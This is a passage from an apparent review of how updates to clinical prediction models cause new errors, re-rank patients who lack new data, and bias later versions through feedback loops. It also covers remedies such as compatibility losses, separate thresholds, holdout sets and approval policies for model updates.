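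They borrow the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. Their compatibility score is

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that version 1 gets right).

In the table of 100 patients, C is 74/80, or 0.925. A score of 1 means version 2 makes no new errors. The score is stricter than any one clinician needs, since a new error misleads only those who trusted the model on that kind of case. But a developer with thousands of users can't track when each of them trusts the model, so Bansal and colleagues count every new error.

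In an experiment on whether compatibility matters to users, online workers played a game in which they sorted 150 objects with an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also request a guaranteed correct answer, which earned nothing. Always accepting the advice also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects the adviser got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, the adviser's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers scored lower than they would have with no update if the better adviser made new kinds of error, and higher if it didn't.

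The game had no medical content. Because the workers saw every recommendation before deciding whether to override it, the result is more relevant to clinicians who see a model's predictions than to those who receive deferred cases without a prediction.

Ordinary retraining does not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained a first model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three tasks, and repeated this 500 times. The second model always ranked cases better, but compatibility, the share of the first model's correct cases that the second also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a logistic regression predicting deaths in hospital. Its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the second model got wrong 60% of the cases the first had got right. A model trained on 200 examples is unusually weak, so an update to a mature clinical model would probably lose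 fewer correct predictions.

The cause is the loss function used in training, which depends only on the true outcome and the new model's prediction. It makes no difference to this loss whether an error is new or old. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

new loss = L + λ · 1{version 1 was right} · L,

where L is the ordinary loss on a case and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cases that version 1 got right therefore have a weight of 1 + λ, and all other cases have a weight of 1. With λ = 1, a new error counts twice as much as a repeated one. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility at almost no cost in performance, but pushing it further reduced performance noticeably.

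Even retraining on identical data can produce prediction flips. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained the same models 100 times to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. The neural networks had almost the same overall performance each time. But when only the random settings in training changed, individual patients' estimated risks varied about as much as when the networks learned from different samples of patients. Logistic regression was much more stable. We therefore need to compare an update with a plain retraining to measure the update's own effect, because retraining alone can change some patients' predictions.

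A hospital might accept some new errors if it could predict which patients they would affect, because it could then send those patients to a clinician or use version 1 for them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for ways to predict new errors, which it calls "negative flips", in updates to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It tested the models on exam questions, mathematics and programming.

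The best sign varied with the task and the update. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities often helped. Combining several such measures rarely beat the best one alone. Sheng and Lu also tested a system that returns high-risk cases to the old model, though none of their tasks was clinical.

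### Changes in ranking

The compatibility score requires a threshold that turns each risk into a yes or a no. Many hospitals instead use risks to rank patients, and a nurse may work down the list as far as time allows. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötleş, Denton and Wiens, 2023) shows that the choice of thresholds can distort the score. In one example, both versions rank every patient perfectly, yet compatibility is 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the new threshold.

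Their alternative counts pairs of patients, each made up of a patient i who did not have the event and a patient j who did. A model orders the pair correctly if it gives j the higher risk. Write o for the old model's risks and u for the updated model's. Rank-based compatibility is

C^R = Σ 1{o_i < o_j} · 1{u_i < u_j} / Σ 1{o_i < o_j},

where both sums cover all such pairs. It is the share of pairs ordered correctly by the old model that the new model also orders correctly. In a small example with 30 pairs, the old model orders 26 correctly and the new one 28. They have 25 in common, so C^R is 25/26, or 0.96.

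AUROC is the share of all pairs that a model orders correctly, so the two measures constrain each other. C^R can't be lower than

(AUROC of old + AUROC of new − 1) / AUROC of old.

If AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.85, C^R must be at least 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81, so the new model could still reverse nearly a fifth of the pairs that the old one ordered correctly.

Like AUROC, C^R does not detect a recalibration that moves patients across a fixed alert threshold without changing their order. Ötleş and colleagues recommend the threshold-based score for systems that send alerts and C^R for systems that rank patients.

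To train more compatible models, they combine the ordinary loss with a smooth approximation of 1 − C^R. They tested this by predicting deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of data in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. In each of 40 repetitions, they trained an original model on data from 1,000 patients, built updates from another 5,000 and tested the updates on 2,577 more. For ordinary training, they had the advantage of choosing from 150 candidate updates.

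With equal weight on performance and compatibility, C^R rose from 0.947 to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.035), so the share of correctly ordered pairs that the update reversed fell by about a third, from 5.3% to 3.4%. AUROC fell by 0.009, with an interval from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so the study can't rule out a real drop in performance. Ötleş and colleagues did not test whether clinicians notice or benefit from the difference.

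### Adding laboratory results

These studies kept the model's inputs the same, but hospitals often update a model by adding a new source of data that only some patients have. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, examined what happens to the patients without the new data. They simulated updates on records of 78,475 visits to a US emergency department, making each prediction three hours after the patient arrived.

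The original model used triage information and vital signs. The update added 25 common laboratory measurements and a marker for whether the patient had any of them. For comparison, Siddappa and colleagues retrained a model on the same visits as the update, but with only the original inputs. By three hours, 83% of patients had laboratory results. The rate was 92% among patients the hospital later admitted and 77% among those it sent home.

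The update was better on average. Its AUROC for predicting admission was 0.802, compared with 0.767 for plain retraining. If staff reviewed the 20% of patients with the highest scores, that group would include 38.4% of all admitted patients instead of 35.9%.

The update was far worse for patients without laboratory results. The list included 4.2% of the admitted patients in this group after the update, compared with 18.8% after plain retraining. In a typical test set of 23,600 visits, 889 admitted patients had no laboratory results, and the number of them on the list fell from about 167 to 38. For each of these patients it lost, the list gained about three admitted patients who had results.

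Siddappa and colleagues then repeated the work on 100,000 stays at a second hospital, and wrote down their hypotheses before training any model there. The catch rate for admitted patients without laboratory results was 4.9% after the update and 22.6% after plain retraining. The loss also appeared when they replaced the linear models with decision trees, and at every list length from 5% to 50% at the first hospital.

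The loss affected every group examined by race, age, sex and type of insurance. At the second hospital, Black patients were the least likely to have had tests by three hours and had the largest relative loss, from 14.9% to 1.6%.

Doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit a patient, so the update could partly be learning their intentions. In a separate experiment, Siddappa and colleagues predicted intensive-care admission or death, which depends less on doctors' earlier plans. A list of the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk caught 30.7% of the critically ill patients who had no laboratory results after retraining, and 22.7% after the update. This loss was smaller than for hospital admission, and each test set had only about 24 such patients, but the second hospital showed a similar fall. All the updates were simulated on old records, so the results show missed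 alerts, not harm to patients. A doctor might have recognised that these patients were ill without an alert.

### Why patients without new data move at all

The update has no new information about a patient without laboratory results, yet two such patients can change places. Siddappa and colleagues explain this with a short proof for linear models. Let x be the old inputs, z the laboratory results, and h a marker that is 1 if the patient has results and 0 otherwise. The updated score is

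w_x · x + w_h · h + w_z · (h z) + b,

where each w is a set of weights and b is a constant. If neither patient has results, h is 0 for both and the two middle terms vanish. The constant cancels when we subtract one score from the other, which leaves

score of j − score of i = w_x · (x_j − x_i).

Their order depends only on the weights for the old inputs. If the old model was also linear, any change in their order must come from a change in those weights.

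The weights change because training estimates all of them together. At the first hospital, the weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41 when the model gained laboratory results. Older patients were more likely to have had tests, so the results probably provided some of the information that age used to provide. But the lower weight also applies to patients who have no results to make up for it.

Suppose two patients are untested. The first is older by one standard deviation, and the second has a heart rate that is higher by 1.5 standard deviations. Heart rate has a weight of 0.30 in both models, so it adds 0.45 to the second patient's score in each. In the old model, age adds 0.55 to the first patient's score, so the first patient ranks higher. In the updated model, age adds only 0.41, so the second patient ranks higher, although nobody has measured anything new about either patient.

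To measure this effect, Siddappa and colleagues calculated C^R separately for pairs in which neither patient, both patients or only one had laboratory results. Of the pairs with no results that the old model had ordered correctly, plain retraining reversed 4.0% and the update reversed 5.7%. Adding the text of chest X-ray reports did not improve prediction and caused almost no extra reversals. Decision trees also mostly avoided the extra reversals, but patients without results still lost their places on the list.

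For hospital admission, the lost places were instead mainly due to the update learning that untested patients are usually less ill. When Siddappa and colleagues added the marker for having test results, but not the results themselves, the catch rate fell from 18.8% to 9.6% with almost no extra reversals.

The update's lower scores were also more accurate on average. In this group, 22.7% of patients were admitted. Plain retraining predicted 33.9%, and the update predicted 26.7%. The update would therefore have looked better on a calibration check, even though it was no better at identifying which untested patients were seriously ill.

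### Keeping the old score or changing the threshold

One remedy is to keep using the old model's score for patients without laboratory results. Their order relative to each other then can't change, but the catch rate for those who were admitted recovered only to 13.9%, because tested patients are on the same list and their new scores can move them above untested patients. Siddappa and colleagues saw a larger effect when they froze the old model and added a separate term for laboratory results. No pair of untested patients changed order, yet the list caught only 7.3% of those who were admitted. Training with the compatibility loss of Ötleş and colleagues raised the figure to 11.3%.

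Separate alert thresholds for tested and untested patients worked much better. Siddappa and colleagues kept the update's scores but reserved about 6% of the list for untested patients, the same share these patients had under plain retraining. The untested patients with the highest scores fill those places, and tested patients fill the rest. The list stays the same length, so staff have no extra alerts to review.

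| Admitted patients on the top-20% list | Plain retraining | Update | Update with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| First hospital, all patients | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Second hospital, without laboratory results | 22.6% | 4.9% | 22.4% |
| Second hospital, all patients | 37.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

This restored the catch rate for untested patients while keeping most of the update's overall gain. But that original rate was already poor, since a list drawn at random would catch 20% of them. At the first hospital, the list also caught fewer admitted Black patients without results than it did after plain retraining (11.7% compared with 14.2%).

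A hospital could reserve more places for untested patients. Doubling their share raised their catch rate to 32.2% and lowered the overall rate to 37.2%, which is still higher than with plain retraining. Clinicians have to decide how to make this tradeoff, because the data can't determine how many places each group should have.

Siddappa and colleagues did not test deferral, but their figures suggest what it would involve. If the system abstained on untested patients, none of them could appear on the list. If it deferred all of them, clinicians would have to assess about 3,900 patients in each test set, in addition to a list of about 4,700. Separate thresholds need no extra reviews, but they depend on someone knowing which group the update has harmed. That was easy here because the records show who has had tests.

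### Compatibility can preserve old errors

A version 2 that copied version 1 exactly would score 1 on compatibility but correct no errors. Siddappa and colleagues therefore report, alongside C^R, the share of pairs ordered wrongly by the old model that the new one orders correctly, which would be 0 for an exact copy. Corrections and new errors can also be counted separately in the table of 100 patients, where version 2 corrects 11 of version 1's 20 errors (55%) and gets wrong 6 of the 80 predictions that version 1 got right (7.5%).

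Among pairs in which both patients had laboratory results, the update corrected 34.5% of the old model's errors, while plain retraining corrected 11.7%. The update also reversed more correct pairs (5.8% against 3.4%), but the trade-off was clearly worthwhile. A hospital that insisted on perfect compatibility would have given up all of those corrections.

For pairs without laboratory results, the update spoiled slightly more pairs than it corrected. It corrected 14.2% of the old model's errors, compared with 11.1% for plain retraining. But the old model made fewer errors than correct orderings, so a given percentage of its errors covers fewer pairs than the same percentage of its correct orderings. Suppose the old model ordered 73 of every 100 such pairs correctly, which is about how well the retrained model did. The update would then correct 3.8 pairs and spoil 4.2, while plain retraining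 would correct 3.0 and spoil 2.9.

Protecting these patients' order also prevents some of the update's corrections. The compatibility loss reduced the share of old errors corrected among these patients from 14.2% to 5.6%, and keeping the old score reduced it to zero. Separate thresholds do not change the scores, so all of the update's corrections remain, along with its new errors.

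## How acting on predictions biases the model that replaces them

An update can also go wrong because clinicians acted successfully on the old model's predictions. When version 1 flags a patient as high-risk, clinicians may treat the patient and prevent the predicted event. The record then shows worrying test results followed by a good outcome, and a version 2 trained on many such records learns to rate similar patients as low-risk. Liley and colleagues use the term "naive updating" for retraining on these outcomes without accounting for the old model's influence on them.

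One of their examples is a score that warns primary-care doctors which patients are likely to need emergency admission. Suppose a drug raises the risk and version 1 of the score detects this. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, so fewer of them are admitted. Version 2 is then trained on the prescriptions patients had at the start of the year and the admissions that followed. Many of the patients recorded as taking the drug stopped soon afterwards, so version 2 underestimates its danger. A doctor who relies on version 2 may leave next year's patients on the drug.

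### What version 2 estimates

Write X for what the hospital knows about a patient when it computes the score, and let Y be 1 if the patient has the event and 0 if not. Call version 1's score ρ₀ and version 2's score ρ₁. Version 1 learned from patients who had no score, so it estimates

E[Y | X],

the share of patients with data X who have the event. Version 2 learned from patients whose clinicians had seen version 1's score, so it estimates

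E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)].

The "do" notation comes from causal inference and marks an action, in this case computing version 1's score and giving it to clinicians. Before version 1 existed, a patient's data were linked to the outcome only through the illness and its usual care. Now the data also affect the outcome through the score and the treatment it prompts.

Version 2's estimate is correct only while version 1 stays in use, because replacing version 1 removes the treatment that made the estimate correct. Naive updating does no harm if nobody acts on the score, as when surgeons use EuroSCORE II only to tell patients their risk of dying after heart surgery. But hospitals mostly install risk models so that clinicians will act on them.

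### A better method can perform worse

In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, replacing a crude risk model with a better-fitting type makes predictions less accurate when clinicians have acted on the first model's scores. Risk depends on two measurements, one of which clinicians can change. Version 1, the crude model, gives a risk of 0.733 to everyone whose measurements add up to more than zero and 0.200 to everyone else. Version 2 is a logistic regression, the same form as the true risk. If nobody acts on the scores, version 1 is off by 0.124 on average and version 2 by 0.056. If clinicians act on version 1's scores and version 2 is fitted to the resulting data, version 2 is off by 0.197.

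This happens because the simulated clinicians lower the measurement for patients with high scores and let it rise for patients with low scores, as if moving resources from one group to the other. A patient just above version 1's cut-off ends up with a risk of about 0.20, and a patient just below it with a risk of about 0.86. A logistic regression can't reproduce this sudden drop.

Real treatments rarely have such large effects, so the example shows only that the reversal is possible. Such a reversal could still lead a hospital to reject the better method. Liley and colleagues advise refitting the old method on the new data as well. If both methods do badly there, the cause is probably the treatment effect rather than the new method.

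### Scores that settle and scores that alternate

Hospitals may update a model many times, and each version changes the outcomes that the next one learns from. As an illustration, take a type of patient whose untreated risk is 0.6. Suppose that clinicians treat more intensively when the score is higher, so that the share who have the event is

0.6 × (1 − current score).

If the next version learns this share perfectly, it becomes the next score.

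| Version | Score | Share who have the event when clinicians act on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.456 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.326 |
| 4 | 0.326 | 0.404 |
| After many updates | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Version 1's high score leads to intensive treatment and few events, so version 2 gives a low score. That leads to light treatment and many events, which push the next score back up. The swings shrink until the score reaches 0.375, which matches the 37.5% event rate that results when clinicians act on it.

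The final score would pass a calibration check, but patients are worse off than they were under version 1. Of every 100 such patients, 37.5 now have the event, compared with 24 when clinicians acted on the untreated risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case. A patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, but the score settles at about 30% and prompts a milder treatment than the patient needs.

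Liley and colleagues prove when scores settle in this way. They assume that each version makes perfect estimates from the latest patients only, and that neither the disease nor the clinicians' response to a given score changes. Let h(z) be the event rate when clinicians act on a score of z. Higher scores prompt more treatment, so h falls as z rises, and h(z) = z at only one score, z₀. If the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at z₀. In the illustration the slope is −0.6, so each score is 60% as far from 0.375 as the one before. The slope is steeper when clinicians respond more strongly to the score and when the treatment works better, so an effective model is more likely to produce alternating scores.

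### Why the error looks like confidence

Suppose the system in the illustration by itself rules out patients who score below 0.25 and defers everyone else to a clinician. Version 1 gives this patient 0.6, so a clinician decides. Version 2 gives 0.24, so the system rules the patient out, nobody provides treatment, and the risk returns to 0.6. Of every 100 such patients, 60 would have the event under version 2, compared with 24 under version 1 if clinicians treated the deferred patients as effectively as before.

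The cut-off also stops the scores from settling. Version 3 would learn from the untreated patients that the risk is 0.6 and defer similar patients to clinicians again. The clinicians would bring the event rate back down to 24%, so version 4 would rule the next patients out. Patients of this type would therefore see a clinician only under odd-numbered versions.

Version 2's confidence would not reveal the error. If it learned from 10,000 such patients, about 2,400 of whom had the event, its estimate of 0.24 would be precise, and more data would make it more precise. An ensemble of networks trained on the same records would agree on that estimate, and COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar patients would not flag these patients. The better version 1 worked, the more confident version 2 would be. If treatment had cut the event rate to 5%, version 2 would predict a 95% chance that the patient would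 not have the event.

A deferral rule learned from past decisions might help even less, because a clinician who predicts an event and then prevents it looks wrong in the records. The rule would then defer to clinicians less often for the patients they had helped most.

A silent trial of version 2 might not expose the problem either. Version 1 would still be prompting treatment during the trial, so the observed rate would be 24%, the same as version 2's prediction, and version 2 would look perfectly calibrated. The extra events would begin only once version 2 had replaced version 1. This casts serious doubt on the second premise of the argument for deferring, that someone can recognise the harm in time.

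### When wrong predictions come true

A prediction can also cause the event it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling feedback loop and gives an example from intensive care. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, clinicians may switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the illness. The patient then dies, the prediction looks correct in the record, and retraining reinforces the mistake.

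Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) named this process error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They exclude the prevented events that Liley and colleagues study, because those begin with a correct prediction and need different remedies. Prevented events make later versions of the model underestimate risk, while self-fulfilling predictions make them overestimate it.

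The same group had already simulated this process in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10% of these patients died. The group set each model's threshold so that it initially wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the patient's recorded outcome to death before retraining.

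The share of survivors wrongly flagged rose with each update, while the AUROC of a logistic regression stayed stable. The corrupted records raised all patients' predicted risk but hardly changed how they ranked by risk. In a test with yearly updates, a model left unchanged since 1997 did better than one retrained on corrupted outcomes but worse than one retrained on the true outcomes.

This was a worst case, in which clinicians followed every wrong prediction and every patient who received one died. When Adam and colleagues let the simulated clinicians sometimes use their own judgement, the false alarms grew much more slowly. Overrides therefore protect future versions of the model as well as the current patient.

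In their 2022 simulations, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression when the initial false-alarm rate was high, because the networks could fit the corrupted records more closely. A threshold with an initial false-alarm rate of 9% gave better long-run results than the one with the best initial F1 score, which had a rate of 19%. Frequent updates did more damage than occasional ones only when the developer discarded older data.

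Finding the corrupted records is much harder. Adam and colleagues tested three methods on two non-medical datasets. Looking for low-confidence predictions worked best on one dataset, but no method beat chance on the other. In the 2020 study, removing low-confidence cases before retraining worked less well than removing cases at random. In both studies, the best practical option was to remove every case that the old model had flagged.

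Adam and colleagues also considered learning to defer as a remedy. They object that it finds cases where the model may err in either direction, while the hospital needs to find the false alarms that turn into outcomes. A method that could do this "would essentially be an oracle", they write, since it would already be able to identify the wrong predictions.

### How large the bias is in practice

Colacci and colleagues estimated the bias for CHARTwatch, a model that has warned of deteriorating patients at a Toronto hospital since 2020 (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025). They used clinician surveys and patients' charts to judge how many of 100 consecutive alerts prevented the predicted outcome. They then simulated retraining at different rates of prevention. The simulation that best matched CHARTwatch assumed that alerts prevented the outcome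 about 10% of the time.

At that rate, the bias changed AUROC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses added up over successive updates. This result is only partly reassuring because, as the Boston simulations showed, a small change in AUROC can accompany a larger error in the predicted risks.

Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, because the alert may have prevented one. This may help, but it could also make the new model overstate the risk, since every remaining patient with an alert had a bad outcome.

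Losses were larger in other simulations. HealthDay (2023) describes a study by Vaid and colleagues that used data from 130,000 critical-care admissions at two US health systems. A model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after retraining, and no updating method worked in every scenario. The study also looked at hospitals that run several models, where acting on one model can harm the performance of others, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* A hospital might therefore bias its mortality model by acting on sepsis alerts, so it would need to record which patients had been affected by any model, not just the one it plans to retrain.

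### Holdout sets

The simplest way to get unbiased outcomes is to withhold the risk score for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a holdout set. Clinicians treat these patients as they would if the model didn't exist, and the developer trains version 2 only on these patients' outcomes. Liley and colleagues point out that a holdout set also works like a clinical trial, since the hospital can compare patients with and without scores to find out whether the score helps.

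The group must be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it goes without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose its size by minimising the total cost

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where N is the number of patients and n the number held out. The average cost for a patient without a score is k₁, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out patients. Costs can be anything the hospital wants to avoid, such as deaths. As n grows, the model improves and k₂(n) falls, but by less and less. The best size is the point where holding out one more patient costs that patient as much as it gains for everyone else.

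Larger populations need a smaller share of their patients in the holdout set. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of the holdout set, the best size grows with the square root of the population size. A population four times as large then needs a holdout set twice as large, so each patient is half as likely to be in it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but has slight risks, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to decide who should take it. If a developer retrained ASPRE without accounting for aspirin's effect, the risk factors of women who had avoided pre-eclampsia because of aspirin would look harmless.

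Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, an update every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women at highest risk. Of the 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best number to hold out is 10,271 (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6%. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the model improves with more data, gives 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years is almost the same for both sizes, 8,172 and 8,164, so the hospital doesn't need to find the exact optimum. They recommend erring towards a larger set, because the number of cases can rise steeply when the set is too small. They had no access to the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves, so the figures are only a rough guide.

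### Is it fair to withhold the score?

The obvious objection is that women in the holdout set are more likely to develop pre-eclampsia. They still receive ordinary care, and some will get aspirin anyway, but existing guidelines are less accurate than ASPRE. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of the women who develop pre-eclampsia are among the 10% whom the guidelines place at highest risk.

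They reply that the alternatives harm more people. A holdout set limits the harm from poor predictions to a small group, whereas naive updating or leaving the model alone eventually gives everyone a less accurate score. They prove that a holdout set leads to less total harm in large populations, assuming that risks drift over time and that a more accurate score leads to better care.

The argument for a holdout set is strong in a large screening programme where care without the score is nearly as good. It is weaker when withholding a score could lead to a death, because the patients put at risk are not the ones who benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that if no patient may go without a score, a holdout set is impossible and the hospital must accept a worse model. Withholding the score is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether it helps, as in any trial of an unproven treatment.

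Patients who had a score but received no treatment can't replace a holdout set, because clinicians would have treated some patients even without a score, and this group leaves all of them out. Records of who received treatment don't remove the bias either. If every woman with a high score takes aspirin, the data contain no untreated women with high scores for comparison. Clinicians may also act on signs of illness that the model doesn't include. If some doctors happen not to use the score, their patients can serve as a natural holdout set, provided that the patients and the doctors' practice are typical.

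Liley and colleagues also consider fixing in advance which treatment each score should trigger, so that the developer can account for the treatment's effect. This takes discretion away from clinicians and may bring the model under medical device regulation. Another option is to keep version 1 in use and have clinicians act on version 2 as an additional score, so that version 2 is used in the setting it was trained in. In simple cases this gradually brings all patients to about the same risk, but the cost of treatment may be very high, and in other cases the scores become chaotic.

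### Deferred patients as a holdout set

The patients a system defers can't serve as a holdout set, even though the system shows no prediction for them. A holdout set has to be random, and the system defers patients because they are difficult. Their outcomes are weak evidence about the patients for whom the model is confident, and naive updating can make the model confidently wrong. If version 2 in the illustration rules out everyone with a score of 0.24, none of those patients will be among the deferred cases used to train version 3.

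The model also influences the outcomes of deferred patients. A clinician who knows that the system has deferred a case may order more tests or watch the patient more closely. If the system defers everyone above a cut-off, the clinician can infer from a deferral that the risk is not low. Clinicians can also learn how the model scores patients and apply that knowledge to patients without scores, which affects ordinary holdout sets too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some clinicians only to patients without scores, if this is ethically acceptable.

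A hospital could instead send a random sample of all patients to clinicians, including those the system would have ruled out, without telling the clinicians why each case was sent. For the patients who would have been ruled out, this is easier to defend than an ordinary holdout set, because they get a clinician's attention in place of an automatic answer. The main drawback is that it takes up clinicians' time.

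Even this sample would not show that the system can safely rule a patient out by itself. It measures risk under a clinician's ordinary care, which patients would lose if the system ruled them out. Adam and colleagues mention a pneumonia model that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, probably because hospitals treated them more intensively. A model trained on a random holdout set from the same hospitals would have learned the same thing. If version 1 always sent a certain type of patient to a clinician, the hospital has no evidence of what happens to those patients without one, so it would be sensible to keep deferring them under version 2, however low their new scores are.

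## Approving an update while keeping the option to abstain

Manufacturers and hospitals that update a model every few months must decide each time whether the new version is good enough to use. Even with unbiased data, a long series of reasonable decisions can gradually make the model worse, which statisticians call bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials that test whether a new drug is non-inferior to an existing one, meaning worse by no more than a small margin. If each new drug can be slightly worse than the last and becomes the standard for the next trial, treatment can get steadily worse even though every drug passed its test.

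In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) looked for the same problem in clinical software. They studied automatic policies, which a regulator would approve once and the manufacturer would then apply to every update without asking again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed this arrangement in a 2019 discussion paper but did not specify the policies.

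A manufacturer might make the model worse unintentionally, by dropping some inputs to make it cheaper or by replacing a complex model with one that clinicians can interpret. But Feng and colleagues point out that companies have changed medical products to extend patents or to make the products harder for competitors to match, so a policy can't assume that manufacturers have good intentions.

### Comparing with the original or the latest version

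They judge each model by its sensitivity and specificity. In their simulations, an update is acceptable if it is better than a reference model on one of the two measures and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. They begin with two simple policies, which differ only in the reference model:

- Baseline compares every update with the original model.
- Reset compares every update with the latest approved version.

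Both use a statistical test at the 5% level, so an unacceptable update should have at most a 5% chance of passing any one test.

Reset allows bio-creep even when every test gives the right answer. An update that raises specificity by 1.25 points and lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points is acceptable. The next update can raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower specificity by 2.5 points, and also be acceptable. After both updates, sensitivity and specificity are each 1.25 points lower than at the start.

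Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that proposed updates of this kind for 200 rounds. The original model's sensitivity and specificity were both about 79%. Under Reset, the manufacturer made about nine updates on average, and both measures fell to about 72%. Under Baseline, both stayed at about 78% because the reference model never changed.

Baseline fails once updates have made the model much better, because a new version can then be far worse than the current one and still beat the original. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline approved about 42 updates over 100 rounds, so the quality of the model in use rose and fell with the proposals. The model ended with a sensitivity of 75%, compared with 80% under Reset, which had failed where Baseline worked.

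Repeated testing adds a second problem, which affects both policies. If a manufacturer proposes 20 unacceptable updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This matters more for software than for drugs because a company can produce a new version every month at little cost.

### Limiting the number of bad approvals

The remedy starts with a stricter definition of a bad approval. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, including the original. A series of small declines then counts as an error even if each one would have passed Reset's test.

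The main policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, for example to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. A new version has to pass a test against each earlier approved version, from the oldest to the newest, and the policy stops testing at the first failure. Each proposed version uses up part of the 0.2, and the policy recovers that part once the version's tests have left the window. If 15 proposals shared the 0.2 equally, each would face a test at about the 1.3% level instead of 5%.

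The length of the window is a compromise. If it were infinite, the policy would never recover any of its budget and would eventually be unable to approve anything. A second, more lenient policy gains extra budget whenever a version proves superior to the previous benchmark, so a manufacturer that makes real improvements can update its model faster.

The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the last column, every proposed version was 4 percentage points better than the current one on both measures, so a policy that is slow to approve updates misses some of that improvement.

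| Policy | Declining proposals, at the end | Alternating proposals, at the end | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Only the policy with a limit avoided a serious failure in the first two simulations and still gained from most of the improvements in the third. However, it delayed good updates.

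But the limit holds only if the ranking of the versions stays roughly the same over time. In one simulation, the proposed versions were worse than the current one on average but better at certain moments. The policy approved some of them at those moments and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a model that was never updated. Averaged over the whole run, the difference was smaller (69% against 71%). Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using the policy. They also suggest that human experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, while the automatic policy handles updates in between.

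This limitation is awkward because hospitals often update a model in response to changes in patients or practice. These policies also always keep some version of the model making predictions, even when no version is good enough.

### Adding abstention to the choices

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) deals with both problems by allowing the system to give no prediction. Its learning-to-approve algorithm treats abstention as one more candidate, with a fixed, known penalty. If every version is performing badly, the system can withhold its predictions for most patients until a better version arrives.

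The algorithm works in rounds, which might last a month or a quarter:

1. The developer proposes a new version and can't change it afterwards. The version joins a pool with all the earlier ones.
2. For each version, the algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on its risk, meaning its average loss per patient on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is a cautious estimate, and the true risk is probably lower.
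3. The algorithm excludes every version whose bound is higher than the abstention cost plus a small margin. Abstention itself always remains available.
4. Several approval strategies, some cautious and some optimistic, divide their weight between abstention and the remaining versions.
5. The algorithm combines the strategies, giving more weight to those with lower past losses. The combined weight on abstention is the probability that the system abstains for any given patient. Otherwise, the system predicts with a weighted average of the versions.
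6. The outcomes of a new batch of patients arrive, and the algorithm uses them to update the weights.

The third step can exclude a good version for lack of data. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one and 0.10 for abstaining, and the margin is 0.02. A version that is wrong about 6 of 75 patients has an error rate of 8%, but its 95% upper bound is about 15%, so the algorithm excludes it. With 24 errors in 300 patients, the error rate would still be 8%, but the bound would be about 11% and the version could stay. A small hospital would therefore abstain more than a large one with an equally good model.

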